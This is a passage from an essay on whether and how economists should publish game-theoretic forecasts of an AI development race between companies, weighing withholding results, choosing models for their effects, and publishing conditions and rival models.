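A developer that slows down after such an appeal may have other reasons, such as a security problem, a shortage of chips or a product that isn't ready. If five out of ten developers slow down in the months after an appeal, but four of them would have done so anyway, the appeal accounts for only one of the five pauses. A company that wanted to show it had responded to the argument could publish the date of its decision and the reasons for it, as the Boston school superintendent did.

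A rival's public agreement is even weaker evidence that it won't race. As with Artemis's promise to hunt stag, a developer that plans to race could agree just as easily. Letting an outside evaluator work inside the company, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, is more informative.

The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, but no leading developer announced one. In van Basshuysen's terms, the letter reached the right people and was relevant to their decisions, but too few of them accepted it.

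### Keeping a result back

Publishing a forecast that two AI developers will probably race could do harm by leading each developer to expect the worst of the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. The usual examples are technical, such as instructions for making a weapon, whereas a forecast of a race gives nobody a new capability.

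Keeping an analysis of the AI race private has limits. A race between two companies is simple enough that someone else will soon write down the same payoff table, and van Basshuysen notes that others can usually reproduce a prediction that its author withholds. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, silence does no good even before then, because the developers race anyway and the regulator who might have changed their payoffs gets no warning. Silence can help only if the forecast might itself start the race, as in the stag hunt. But in that case the economist has also found a better equilibrium, and her silence keeps that from the developers too.

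### Choosing a model for its effects

A scientist could publish whichever model would make people behave best. *Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann 2025) considers when scientists may do this. Critics such as Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard say they never may, because scientists who pick a model for its effects replace the public's values with their own while appearing only to report the facts.

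Ortmann's main example, climate change, is closely related to the AI race. Economists and official reports have often described climate change as a tragedy of the commons, in which each country does best to keep polluting whatever the others do. The philosopher Matthew Kopec suggested in 2017 that this description may be self-fulfilling, because governments that believe it see no point in cutting emissions. Ortmann and Walter Veit replied that if so, researchers should favour models that leave more room for cooperation, such as those that include repeated dealings or the other benefits of clean energy. They argued that the evidence does not settle which model is right.

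Ortmann's general argument is that once a model is already affecting the people it describes, a scientist can keep using it, say nothing or replace it. Each option will affect what those people do, so each is a decision made for them without their consent. Since the scientist has to choose one, Ortmann concludes that at least one must be justifiable.

Even if some choice must be permissible, it may be to keep an unwelcome model that fits the evidence rather than replace it. The argument also assumes that the model is already having an effect. Ortmann thinks Kopec made a convincing case for this in climate policy, but the records from Washington do not come close to establishing it for models of the AI race.

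A model can be false and still produce the outcome it predicts. For example, governments in a stag hunt might race because they believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A researcher who corrects the payoff table would not be manipulating them.

In the more troubling reverse case, the economist believes that A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma but publishes a stag hunt because she hopes that both will pace. If A believes her and B does its own calculations, A paces and gets 0 while B races and gets 5. If she had told the truth, A would have raced and got 2. Despite her good intentions, she would have hurt the company that trusted her, and neither developer would have reason to believe her next paper.

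### Publishing the conditions, and letting others disagree

Publishing the result together with what it depends on is more honest. For the stag hunt, this would mean printing both equilibria, the payoffs behind them and how confident each developer must be that the other will pace. A regulator could then see which payoff to change, and a developer could see what evidence about its rival would be useful. A reader who disputed the risk estimate could substitute another and see whether the result changed.

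A conditional claim can still do harm when it is published. Ortmann imagines an economist who truthfully announces that a bank will fail if 10 per cent of its customers withdraw their money. Customers who hear this may worry that others will withdraw theirs, and soon a withdrawal by 5 per cent may be enough to start a run. A statement that both developers will race if each expects the other to could unsettle them in the same way.

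Public accounts of an analysis may also leave out its conditions. Van Basshuysen quotes the economist Diane Coyle's observation that confident statements of extreme views attract more public attention than careful ones. A newspaper might report an analysis that finds two equilibria and a threshold under the headline "AI race inevitable, economists find". Researchers can make this less likely by putting the second equilibrium in the title or the first lines of the abstract instead of in an appendix.

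Full disclosure has another drawback in the stag hunt, because a paper that treats both equilibria evenly is less likely to make mutual pacing a focal point. The economist can avoid this by proving that both equilibria exist and then recommending one, as long as she makes clear that the recommendation is not part of the proof.

Van Basshuysen worries more about research whose influence exceeds its quality than about whether research changes the world. His example is a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked public debt above 90 per cent of national income to negative economic growth. Governments used it to justify spending cuts. In 2013, Thomas Herndon and his colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other faults that seriously undermined the result. By then, several other studies had reported findings similar to Reinhart and Rogoff's, which probably added to the paper's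 influence.

His remedy is to encourage rival models. He gives much of the responsibility for this to journals, universities and the press, since no single author controls how far a paper spreads. In AI, a funder could pay one group to model companies that can watch each other and another to model companies that cannot. Rivals help only if they work independently. If two groups estimate the risk of disaster with equally large and unrelated errors, averaging their estimates halves the variance of the error. If the second group copies the first one's assumptions, the average is no better than the original, but readers will trust it more.

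| What the economist does | In a prisoner's dilemma | In a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the result back | Both developers race, and the regulator gets no warning | Developers keep the expectations they had |
| Publishes only a forecast of racing | Developers race as before, but the regulator may act | The forecast may start the race |
| Publishes the conditions and every equilibrium | The regulator learns which payoffs to change | Developers learn that pacing could last, but may still doubt each other |
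| Encourages rival models | Others may find mistakes in the payoffs | Others may find mistakes, but competing recommendations make coordination harder |

An economist rarely knows which column of the table applies. That uncertainty is a reason to publish the conditions, the only option in the table that tells readers how to find out. It also suggests that rival groups can start by arguing about the payoffs, where disagreement exposes mistakes. If they agree that the game is a stag hunt, they can then recommend the same equilibrium, so that the developers do not have to guess which paper the other has read.
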